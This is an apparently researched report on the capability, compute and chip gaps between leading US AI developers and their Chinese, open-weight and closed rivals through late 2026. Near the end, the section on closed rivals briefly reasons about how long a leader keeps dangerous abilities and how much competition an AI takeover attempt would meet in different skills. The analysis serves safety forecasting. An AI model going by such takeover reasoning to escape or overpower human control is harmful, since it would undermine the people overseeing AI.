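Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It ranked at or near the top of several popular rankings, and within days Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that a gap of six to eight months had shrunk to "a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

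There was real evidence for this. Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Fable 5, then 37 days old, and GPT-5.6 Sol, then seven days old. It beat both in the evaluator Arena's ranking for building web pages. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index.

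On the ECI, however, scaling01 found a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Moonshot had published results on 35 benchmarks, 24 of them visual tasks or tasks for AI agents. None tested hacking or very long texts, and few tested mathematics. Even on this selection, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. A week after the announcement, UK AISI and CAISI reported the large gap in hacking.

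Some people who used or studied Kimi K3 also doubted that its scores reflected general ability. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark, who has a stake in the answer as a co-founder of Anthropic, suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model to popular benchmarks at the expense of other skills. Cloutier and colleagues, who had less obvious reason to favor either side, thought K3 might outscore Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, but they still preferred Fable for daily work.

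The claim that the gap had suddenly collapsed also relied on comparing different companies' models on different tests. Axios compared Moonshot's Kimi K3 with CAISI's April estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the frontier. On the ECI, Moonshot's lag had shrunk by only about three weeks since its previous model, not half a year. Kimi K3 was within weeks of the leaders in web design and some everyday coding, but months behind in mathematics and hacking.

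All these figures measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. scaling01 also estimated how long the follower would need to reach the leader's current level. Extending the trend in Moonshot's scores suggests that the company would match Claude Mythos Preview in late December, about eight and a half months after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. This forward-looking gap is nearly twice the backward-looking one because Anthropic's model was a large jump. It is the relevant gap for estimating how long a leader could keep a particular dangerous ability to itself, although it depends on trends continuing.

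### GLM-5.3 and post-training on an old base

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 59 days after GLM-5.2. On its Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3*, the company attributes every gain to post-training on an unchanged base model. The score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 4.6% to 28.3% (van Weelie, 2026, *Z.ai releases GLM-5.3*). Constellation Research reported that Z.ai had widened the range of practice tasks so that they resembled whole pieces of expert work more than coding exercises. The model's hacking ability improved faster than the company had expected.

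These are Z.ai's own results, and TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) notes that the 50% gain was on an internal test. The outside assessments do confirm a very large improvement in GLM-5.3's hacking. They can't show that post-training was the only cause, but Z.ai had little reason to hide a new base model, which would have been an achievement in itself.

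GLM-5.3 shows that post-training can be quick, but not that it is cheap. Z.ai "substantially scaled" its post-training, according to Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026), and the sources don't give the cost. If post-training budgets keep growing, as Amodei expected, a follower with few chips will lose the advantage that DeepSeek had with R1. Leaders can post-train their old models too, but post-training still lets a follower respond to a new idea without first spending months on a new base model.

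### Copying ideas and hiring people

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 relied partly on methods that others had published, such as mixture-of-experts, and partly on DeepSeek's own improvements. Published research also helps leaders, so it narrows the gap only if followers learn more from leaders than leaders learn from them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that the difference is probably not large, because leading companies read the followers' papers too. It also reports that two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai's parent company), still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. They wouldn't need so many experiments if they could simply copy working methods.

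A follower can sometimes reconstruct a result from very little information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies had reasoning models within months of o1. These teams may have needed to know only that the result was possible and roughly how to achieve it.

Cottier's study has the best evidence on how much it helps developers to know that an approach works. It found that publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up the models that followed more than anything else did. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips, but hadn't realized how useful such a large language model would be. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had published nothing, someone else would have made the same discovery about six months later, with a 90% confidence interval of one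 to 18 months. The delay would probably be shorter today for an ordinary improvement, because every developer now expects bigger training runs to produce better models. It could still be long for a new kind of training, such as the one used for o1.

Hiring can transfer knowledge that nobody has published. Anthropic's founders, for example, included people who had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI. Few people may be needed. Cottier estimated that a group with a computing budget of about $10 million could have replicated GPT-3 with around four people who had two years of relevant experience between them. However, the market for researchers seems to favor the leaders. Epoch AI puts pay for junior researchers at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese researchers who move to American institutions stay there. This route is the hardest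 to assess because nobody has measured how many months a follower saves by hiring from a leader.

### How much distillation explains

When R1 came out, reports were already circulating that DeepSeek had distilled Western models. Guo and colleagues reply that they trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. They concede that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly, but they deny adding any on purpose. DeepSeek couldn't have copied o1's reasoning directly, because OpenAI showed users only the final answers. This and the published recipe make distillation an unlikely explanation for most of R1's reasoning skill, although it may have helped the base model.

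The later accusations are more specific. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting Claude's outputs through millions of exchanges and training on them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using Claude Fable's best outputs to improve Kimi K3. If Kratsios meant Claude Fable 5, Moonshot announced K3 only 37 days after that model's public release. That is enough time to affect the last stage of post-training but not to build a base model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

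Dean Ball of OpenAI said that distillation could not explain the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3. His view carries some weight because OpenAI competes with Moonshot and has itself blamed distillation for China's progress. Kyle Chan of the think tank Brookings Institution agreed with Ball.

The Decoder, by contrast, argues that Kimi K3's scores suggest Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced hacking help, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn plenty of coding and general knowledge but little hacking. Kimi K3's scores fit that pattern, but they would look the same if Moonshot had simply not trained its model to hack. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building attacks, a skill that is hard to copy from Claude because of the blocked requests, so Z.ai probably got most of that skill from its own training.

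Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation can reduce the computing power needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Part of the evidence comes from smaller Alibaba models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. The largest scored 72.6% on AIME, close to R1's 79.8%, but the smallest scored only 28.9%. About four billion tokens of R1's output are enough for this kind of training, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. The savings vary enormously between tests, and distilled models tend to do worse outside the skills they copied.

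Epoch AI expresses the saving in computing power, not in months. For a rough conversion, suppose distillation lets a follower build the same model with $s$ times less computing power, and that the follower's effective computing power, meaning its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, grows by a factor of $g$ each year. Without distillation the follower would reach the same level later by

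$$\frac{\ln s}{\ln g} \text{ years}.$$

Take $s = 3$ as an example of "several times". If the follower never adds chips and its methods improve fourfold a year, as in Amodei's guess, $g = 4$ and distillation saves about nine and a half months. If it also triples its chips every year, $g = 12$ and the saving is about five months. Either saving is as long as many of the measured lags, so a follower that saved that much across all skills might be roughly twice as far behind without distillation. The true effect is probably smaller, because the largest savings are in narrow skills and a follower still has to do its own reinforcement learning to get good at long tasks.

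## How far behind trailing developers are in computing power

Trailing developers are much further behind in computing power than in test scores. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek used about $4.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out in December 2025. OpenAI had used five times as much on GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Yet V3.2 scores higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with 146.5 to GPT-4's 126.0.

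A time lag can be measured in computing power as well as in scores. When V3.2 was released, at least 32 months had passed since someone first trained a model with as much compute as it used, but only seven and a half months since OpenAI released o3, which scores slightly higher than V3.2.

### Training compute

Other leading Chinese models look similar. This table gives Epoch's estimates as multiples of GPT-4's training compute:

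| Model | Released | Training compute (GPT-4 = 1) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1 | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.6 | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 0.19 | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 24 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.1 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 0.20 | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 0.21 | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 0.28 | 148.2 |

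The size of the compute gap depends on which American model represents the frontier. Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's compute. DeepSeek-V3.2 used less than a hundredth of Grok 4's, yet scored only one point lower. GPT-5 is probably the fairer comparison, because Epoch AI suspects that xAI trained Grok 4 inefficiently. Epoch calls its figures for both GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

In January 2025, Epoch AI estimated the compute lag of Chinese language models from trends in the largest training runs. Since late 2021, training compute had grown 2.9-fold a year in China and 4.8-fold a year elsewhere. At that pace, Chinese developers would need about two years to reach the level others had already reached. Fitting the trends differently gave an estimate of a year and a half.

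This estimate is the time Chinese developers would need to reach the compute that developers outside China already had, whereas most published score lags measure how long ago the leading models reached the trailing models' scores. Growth of 2.9-fold a year multiplies compute by 8.4 in two years. Developers outside China had needed only about 16 months to grow by that factor, so the compute lag measured the second way was about 16 months. That is still more than twice Chinese models' average score lag of seven months.

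If both trends had continued, the gap would now be more than twentyfold. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported that the gap in training compute had grown, though not dramatically, for both Chinese and open-weight models.

Open-weight models had been closer in 2024. Time reported that year that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. Meta had used eleven times as many chip-hours to train it as DeepSeek later used for V3, which suggests that Llama used more training compute than GPT-4. If so, open-weight models were less than 16 months behind in compute in July 2024. Chinese companies with far fewer chips have since built most of the best open-weight models.

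### Turning a compute gap into months

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes an "access effect", in which more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance over time. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to reach that level, and better chips reduce the price of each operation. This lets developers with little compute match older results.

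Suppose the leader needed compute $K$ to reach some capability, and a rival has $K/R$. If the compute needed for that capability falls $g$-fold a year, the rival can reach it after $L$ years, where

$$\frac{K}{g^L} = \frac{K}{R}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}.$$

If a trailing developer has a tenth of the leader's computing power, and the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, the trailing developer is $\ln 10 / \ln 3 \approx 2.1$ years behind. This is far longer than the lags measured in benchmark scores.

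Nobody knows $g$ precisely. Pilz and colleagues cite a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for 93% accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, which makes $g$ about 2.5. They also cite the company Mosaic's claim to have matched GPT-3 two years later for a tenth of the price. That is about a 3.2-fold fall each year, but part of it came from cheaper hardware. Amodei guessed that the cost of language models fell fourfold a year. DeepSeek-V3.2 used a fifth of GPT-4's compute less than three years later and is a far better model, so $g$ must have been at least 1.8 and was probably much higher.

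Efficiency gains also help the leader. If a new method makes training three times as efficient, a rival with 1 unit of compute can do what used to take 3, and a leader with 10 units can do what used to take 30, so the gap is still tenfold. Pilz and colleagues call each developer's improvement on a fixed budget the performance effect. By the time the rival reaches the leader's old level, the leader has advanced further, so the developers with the most compute tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, even as older capabilities spread.

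The 2.1 years assume that the rival has a tenth of the compute the leader used when it first reached the capability. Published compute gaps usually compare what the two have now. If the leader's compute grows $h$-fold a year, it used less when it trained the older model that the rival is now matching. For a gap of $R$ today, the backward-looking lag is

$$L = \frac{\ln R}{\ln (gh)}.$$

The difference is large. Epoch's 2025 trend outside China gives $h = 4.8$. Going only by GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI's training compute grew about 1.6-fold a year. For a tenfold gap today, the lags in months are:

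| Yearly efficiency gain ($g$) | Leader's compute constant | Leader's compute grows 1.6-fold | Leader's compute grows 4.8-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 30 | 20 | 11 |
| 3 | 25 | 18 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 15 | 9 |

Much of the apparent contradiction between the compute gap and the score lag comes from using the table's first column when one of the others applies. But even the shortest lag in the table is longer than most of the measured score lags, so trailing developers must also be getting more capability out of each operation.

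The same formula shows how much more. If the measured lag is $L$, the follower has to use its compute more efficiently than the leader by a factor of $R/(gh)^L$. With $R = 10$ and $g = 3$, the factor is:

| Measured lag | Leader's compute grows 1.6-fold | Leader's compute grows 4.8-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| 6 months | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 9 months | 3.1 | 1.4 |

### Why followers do better than the formula predicts

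Followers may be better at inventing efficient methods. A developer short of chips has a strong reason to economize, and it risks less money if a bold experiment fails. DeepSeek has published several methods that save compute. Two training runs of similar size provide a little evidence for this. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b came out within two weeks of each other in 2025 and used almost the same training compute, but Alibaba's model scored 145.8 on the ECI and OpenAI's scored 140.8. The uncertainty ranges overlap, though, and gpt-oss-120b was not OpenAI's best work.

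Epoch AI doubts that followers innovate faster overall. Testing a new method at scale takes a lot of compute, and leaders have more. Some inventions also save more compute in larger training runs, so they help leaders most. The biggest recent ideas, such as modern language models and reasoning, came from Google and OpenAI. Pilz and colleagues add that leading developers increasingly keep their methods secret. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Some leaders or their partners also design their own chips and can use them earlier and more cheaply than outsiders. On this view, $g$ is probably higher for leaders than for followers, which would make the short lags even harder to explain.

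Copying the leader's methods helps a follower, but it takes time. Epoch AI points out that even a follower that understood a new method on the day the leader released it might need about three months to train a model with it. The leader keeps improving in the meantime. The academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 used perhaps half as much compute as DeepMind, but its system scored only 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%.

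Distillation fits the numbers better. Epoch guesses that it reduces the computing power needed severalfold but not tenfold, which roughly matches the factors for a lag of four to six months. This doesn't show that distillation is the cause, because any other advantage of the same size would fit equally well.

Overstated scores could account for part of the rest. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of about nine months on private tests. At nine months, followers need to be only 1.4 to 3.1 times as efficient as leaders. If those tests are right, there is less extra efficiency to explain, and distillation may not be needed to explain it.

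DeepSeek-R1-0528 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ECI three months later with an eighth of the training compute, which is especially hard to explain by ordinary progress in algorithms. With $g = 3$, that eightfold reduction should have taken almost two years. For ordinary progress to achieve it in three months, methods would have to improve about 4,000-fold a year. R1-0528 must have benefited from something else, perhaps DeepSeek's concentration on mathematics and science.

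Diminishing returns shrink the score gap but not the time lag, so they are a less promising explanation than they seem. However, once a leader has nearly solved a task, more compute hardly improves its result, and Pilz and colleagues show that followers can then catch up. Several public benchmarks have such a ceiling, but open-ended work, such as finding new ways to break into computers, may not.

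### What companies spend

Leading developers have much larger total budgets but spend only a small part of them on the final training of any one model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated this share for three companies. For MiniMax and Z.ai, they used the spending both companies disclosed when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and estimated training costs from the sizes of their published models.

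| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

OpenAI spent 23 times as much on R&D compute as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax, but only about 18 and 15 times as much, respectively, on the final training runs that produce models. This smaller gap helps explain why companies with such unequal budgets release models only months apart. It doesn't explain why DeepSeek-V3.2 beat models that used more training compute, because that comparison leaves out experiments and other spending.

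The rest of OpenAI's R&D compute went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. If followers could skip most of the experiments by learning from the leader, they should spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's figure is also uncertain, because a single family of video models accounts for about 40% of its estimated training cost. Without that family, MiniMax's share falls to around 12%. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion.

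A leader could put more of its compute into one model to pull ahead. If OpenAI had spent its whole 2024 R&D budget on a single run, that run could have been about ten times as large as all its final runs combined. That increase is equivalent to about two years of efficiency gains when $g = 3$. This is an upper limit, because without experiments OpenAI would have had a worse training recipe. Still, small lags between released models are weak evidence about what a leader could do by concentrating its chips.

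Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI. Richer Chinese developers such as Alibaba can probably spend much more than those two. But at a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, still named computing power as the most significant disadvantage, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Speakers there put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20%.

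### Chips in the United States and China

Mantell and Stewart reported in November 2026 that about 72% of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a sevenfold gap. New capacity has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If total capacity grows at the same rate, China now has roughly as much as the United States had 26 months ago.

These shares count chips by location, but Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, and several competing companies divide the American total, so no single developer has anything like a sevenfold advantage over all of China.

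*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) examines one of the largest Chinese data center sites, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to count the cooling units on each building and estimated how much heat these could remove, which limits how much power the computers inside can use. They excluded one group of buildings because it had too little cooling for AI chips. For the rest, they used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips it had installed.

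They estimated Horinger's computing capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much. Only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed seem likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The world's largest data center had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and 100,000 that September, according to Epoch AI. By this measure, Huawei's Horinger data center was 26 months behind, roughly the same lag as for China as a whole. The lag may grow, since Epoch AI projects in *Huawei Horinger* that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, a level that the world's largest data center had passed by February 2025.

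Other Chinese sites could grow faster. Z.ai has started operating a one-gigawatt center that uses only Chinese-made chips, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre*, which cites a Bloomberg report. If Z.ai filled the center and matched Horinger's computing capacity per watt, it would have nearly 500,000 H100-equivalents there. It probably has far fewer so far, since the report mentions only several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each.

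Electricity doesn't seem to be China's main constraint. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts data-center capacity of all kinds at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 gigawatts in China, a gap of little more than twofold.

China's main constraint is chips. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. At 0.76 H100-equivalents each, they have less computing power in total than Colossus 2. Huawei's production is limited by its supply of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to avoid leaving it idle. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying these ratios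 gives Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's total output of computing power in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028.

For these reasons Chinese developers still depend on foreign chips, especially for training. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, and expects developers to prefer training on Western chips for at least the next few years. It concluded from job advertisements that Chinese companies often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pre-train large ones.

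### Export rules and renting chips abroad

Because Chinese chip production is so small, American export rules can change the compute gap quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The Council was arguing against such sales, but its view of Huawei's output agrees with Epoch's. It says that even if Huawei's output grew a hundredfold by 2027, it would be less than half of Nvidia's.

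Chinese developers have also rented Nvidia chips in data centers outside China, which avoids importing them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Citing unnamed sources, The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it can no longer rent any chips abroad.

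Slower releases would lengthen Moonshot's average lag even if each new model started as close to the frontier as Kimi K3.1 Pro did. Releasing once a year instead of every six months would raise the average from about 155 days to about 247 days.

New models would probably start further behind as well. If a follower's compute stops growing while the leader's continues to, the backward-looking lag grows each year by

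$$\frac{\ln h}{\ln (gh)} \text{ years}.$$

With $g = 3$, that is four to seven months a year, depending on whether the leader's compute grows 1.6-fold or 4.8-fold. The effect of the new rule depends on how strictly the US government applies it and on how many chips Chinese companies can smuggle or buy at home. The rule is only weeks old, so it can't have affected any of the measured lags.

### Equal models, unequal chips

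How much it helps to run more copies of a model depends on the work. Suppose two actors have the same model, but actor A has a million H100-equivalents and actor B has 100,000, and each working copy needs one (an invented figure). Some of a project can be divided among all the copies, while some has to happen in order because each step depends on the one before. If the ordered part takes $s$ days and the rest takes $w$ copy-days, $n$ copies finish in

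$$T = s + \frac{w}{n} \text{ days}.$$

The table shows four projects that would each take actor B 100 days:

| Example | Ordered part | Actor A | Actor B | A's speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking millions of separate programs for flaws | 0 days | 10 days | 100 days | 10 times |
| Mostly separate experiments | 20 days | 28 days | 100 days | 3.6 times |
| Half separate, half ordered | 50 days | 55 days | 100 days | 1.8 times |
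| One long chain of steps | 90 days | 91 days | 100 days | 1.1 times |

A tenfold advantage in chips therefore helps a lot with work that divides easily and very little with a single long chain of steps. Actor A can partly get around this limit by using its chips to run faster copies instead of more copies, as Pilz and colleagues also mention.

Actor A could instead run only as many copies as actor B and spend ten times as much on each task, which is about the ratio between the costs of Claude Opus 5.5's maximum and low effort settings. Actor A's copies would then perform better, so actor B could in effect be many months behind despite having the same model.

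A count of H100-equivalents may understate the leader's advantage. Mantell and Stewart note that newer chips can outperform older ones at running models by more than their raw speed suggests, and the leaders tend to have the newest chips. But customers use much of a leader's inference compute, and their demand has been growing much faster than supply, so in ordinary times a leader can use only part of its chips for its own projects.

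More inference compute can also make the next model better. Epoch AI expects leading developers to run more and better AI systems to speed up their own research. In April 2026 it judged that the gains so far were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Such a change would break the assumption that efficiency gains help everyone equally. If the leader's methods improved fivefold a year while a follower's improved threefold, a tenfold gap in effective computing power would become almost seventeenfold after one year, even if neither bought more chips.

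## Closed rivals and unreleased models

A developer with a model as good as the leader's may still have too few chips to resist the leader. The developers with resources closest to the leader's are mostly other companies that keep their best models closed, so the gaps between these companies may matter more than how far open-weight models lag.

### The gap between companies

The table uses Epoch AI's September 2026 scores to show each company's best released model on three dates. The lag in brackets runs from the day another company first released a model that scored at least as high. The usual definition would count a former leader's lag from its own old record, which would put OpenAI nearly four months behind in August 2026, although it was less than a point below the top score.

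| Company | 1 July 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 13 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 147.5 (leader) | 155.1 (leader) | 161.7 (2.1 months) |
| Anthropic | 143.0 (3.0 months) | 150.0 (4.8 months) | 162.5 (leader) |
| Google | 145.8 (2.5 months) | 153.1 (0.7 months) | 157.1 (5.3 months) |
| xAI | 141.0 (6.4 months) | 146.9 (8.5 months) | 156.2 (6.2 months) |
| Meta | 133.0 (9.6 months) | 133.0 (15.6 months) | 155.2 (6.2 months) |
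| Best open-weight model | 142.0 (6.4 months) | 146.5 (8.5 months) | 157.3 (5.3 months) |

On these dates the second company was at most two and a half months behind the leader, while the best open-weight model was at least five months behind. The third company was further back than the second, and by August 2026 it was no closer to the lead than the best open-weight model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowly outscored everything Google, xAI and Meta had released. Anthropic therefore had one close rival at that point, followed by a group of closed and open-weight developers five or six months behind.

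The order can change within months. Anthropic was about six months behind Epoch's trend line just before it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and two weeks ahead of it when it released Claude Fable 5 the following June. Google fell from under a month behind the trend with Gemini 3 Pro to more than eight months behind in August 2026. It had released only its smaller Flash models since February, so the lag may reflect its release schedule more than its ability. By 23 October, Mantell and Stewart put Google's new Gemini 4 Argon at 166, level with Claude Fable 5.1, which had been released 52 days earlier.

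Meta made the largest single jump. In early April 2026, its best model with a score was still Llama 4 Maverick, almost 19 months behind the frontier. Muse Spark, released on 8 April, cut the gap to under five months. A rich company that looks far behind can apparently close most of the gap with one release, so a list of near-peers based on today's scores could soon be out of date.

### How long each lead lasted

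Since the start of 2025, the top position on the Epoch Capabilities Index has passed from one company to another seven times:

| Leader | Model that took the lead | Date | Margin over the old record | Length of lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 6.6 points | 200 days |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 2.0 points | 16 days |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 2.4 points | 216 days |
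| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 2.8 points | 23 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 2.0 points | 180 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 0.8 points | 86 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 2 points | 67 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 5 points | about a week |

OpenAI led for about four-fifths of the time between January 2025 and November 2026. Neither xAI nor Meta ever led.

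Most of the margins are too small to be certain which model was better. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by less than a point, and the uncertainty range for each score is about six points wide. If GPT-5.5 Pro was the better model, OpenAI's third lead lasted until at least 1 September, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch has since changed its statistical method so that it can give the probability that one model is better than another. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart put the chance that GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%, although the two had shared first place in October. They put the chance that GPT-6 Astra was more capable than the older Fable 5.1 at 99%.

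A leader can also stay in front either because its models are hard to match or because it releases a better one before anyone matches the last. For the crowded-world argument, the time rivals take to match each record-setting model is therefore more useful than the length of a lead. Epoch's scores include eight models that set a record between March 2025 and February 2026. On average, another company released a model at least as good after 100 days, with individual times ranging from 16 to 216 days, and open-weight developers took about 210 days. The 216-day figure overstates the lead of OpenAI's o3, because Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of it after 84 days.

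By this measure, the best closed rival caught up roughly twice as fast as the best open-weight developer. A three-month lag is still long if AI progress becomes much faster.

### Equal scores, unequal work

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 at release, five points above GPT-6 Astra. At the recent trend of 14 points a year, that lead equals more than four months of progress. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2 within days.

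GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 did not tie on tasks drawn from jobs at Epoch AI. Hong tested them and four other models on these tasks and graded the results by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Kan and colleagues ran a different test of professional work and ranked the same two models in the opposite order. They also thought Google's Gemini 4 Neon was an impressive improvement but overrated, so Google may rank higher than it should.

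Models with similar ECI scores can differ widely in how much real work they complete, as an earlier pair shows. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often human judges considered AI agents' work on real freelance projects at least as good as a paid professional's. The rate was 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, although Fable 5 was less than four points ahead on the ECI. Claude Opus 4.8 had a higher rate than GPT-5.5, at 8.3%, although its ECI score was about a point lower.

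Fable 5's success rate was two and a half times GPT-5.5's partly because both models usually failed, and when success is rare, a moderate advantage in ability produces a large ratio between success rates. Fable 5's odds of success were 2.8 times those of GPT-5.5. On projects that GPT-5.5 completed half the time, the same odds ratio would give Fable 5 a success rate of about 74%, which is only about one and a half times as high. Such an advantage might decide a contest over something neither side's AI can do reliably.

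Companies also lead in different fields at the same time. On Lee's separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. At the general rate of progress, OpenAI was one or two months ahead overall and two or three months behind in software. The overall order also depended on the test. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) found that the comparisons then in circulation used an outdated version of an independent index, on which Anthropic led by 66 to 61. Both models scored 53 on the current version.

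The leader's nearest rival may match it in one skill and trail it by months in another. Open-weight models are similarly uneven, but OpenAI and Anthropic each lead in at least one skill. A takeover attempt that relied on software engineering would have faced weaker competition in September 2026 than one that relied on mathematics.

### How long companies hold models back

Every lag given so far compares models that companies have released or at least announced. Evidence about the models they had before then comes mostly from the companies themselves. It gives only a minimum for how long a model existed before its developer made it public, because outsiders usually learn of a model when the developer reveals it.

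OpenAI's o3 has the clearest dates. According to Epoch AI's records, OpenAI published o3's results on 20 December 2024 and released the model on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. Google first took the lead among released models in the spring of 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best for 16 days, but OpenAI had announced o3 more than three months earlier. If the December version of o3 was about as good as the released one, Google did not have the best model during those 16 days.

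The delay was apparently shorter for GPT-6 Astra. *Astra is worth the fuss. We’re still keeping Fable*, a review published at launch, says OpenAI had spent weeks previewing the model's mathematics results and explaining why its hacking ability called for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, adds that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI gave it to some organizations first and promised it to all paying users within days.

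Outsiders had also used Anthropic's Fable 5.2 before 9 November. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes using it "quite a bit" before the public launch. Two days earlier, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reported that a research system built by PSI had used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing. That model could have been Fable 5.2 or a stronger one.

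Some models are not public, such as Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician", which Epoch's May data list as unreleased and without an ECI score. Anthropic and OpenAI require organizations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Z.ai, by contrast, held back GLM-5.3's weights for only two weeks while vetted security partners tested it.

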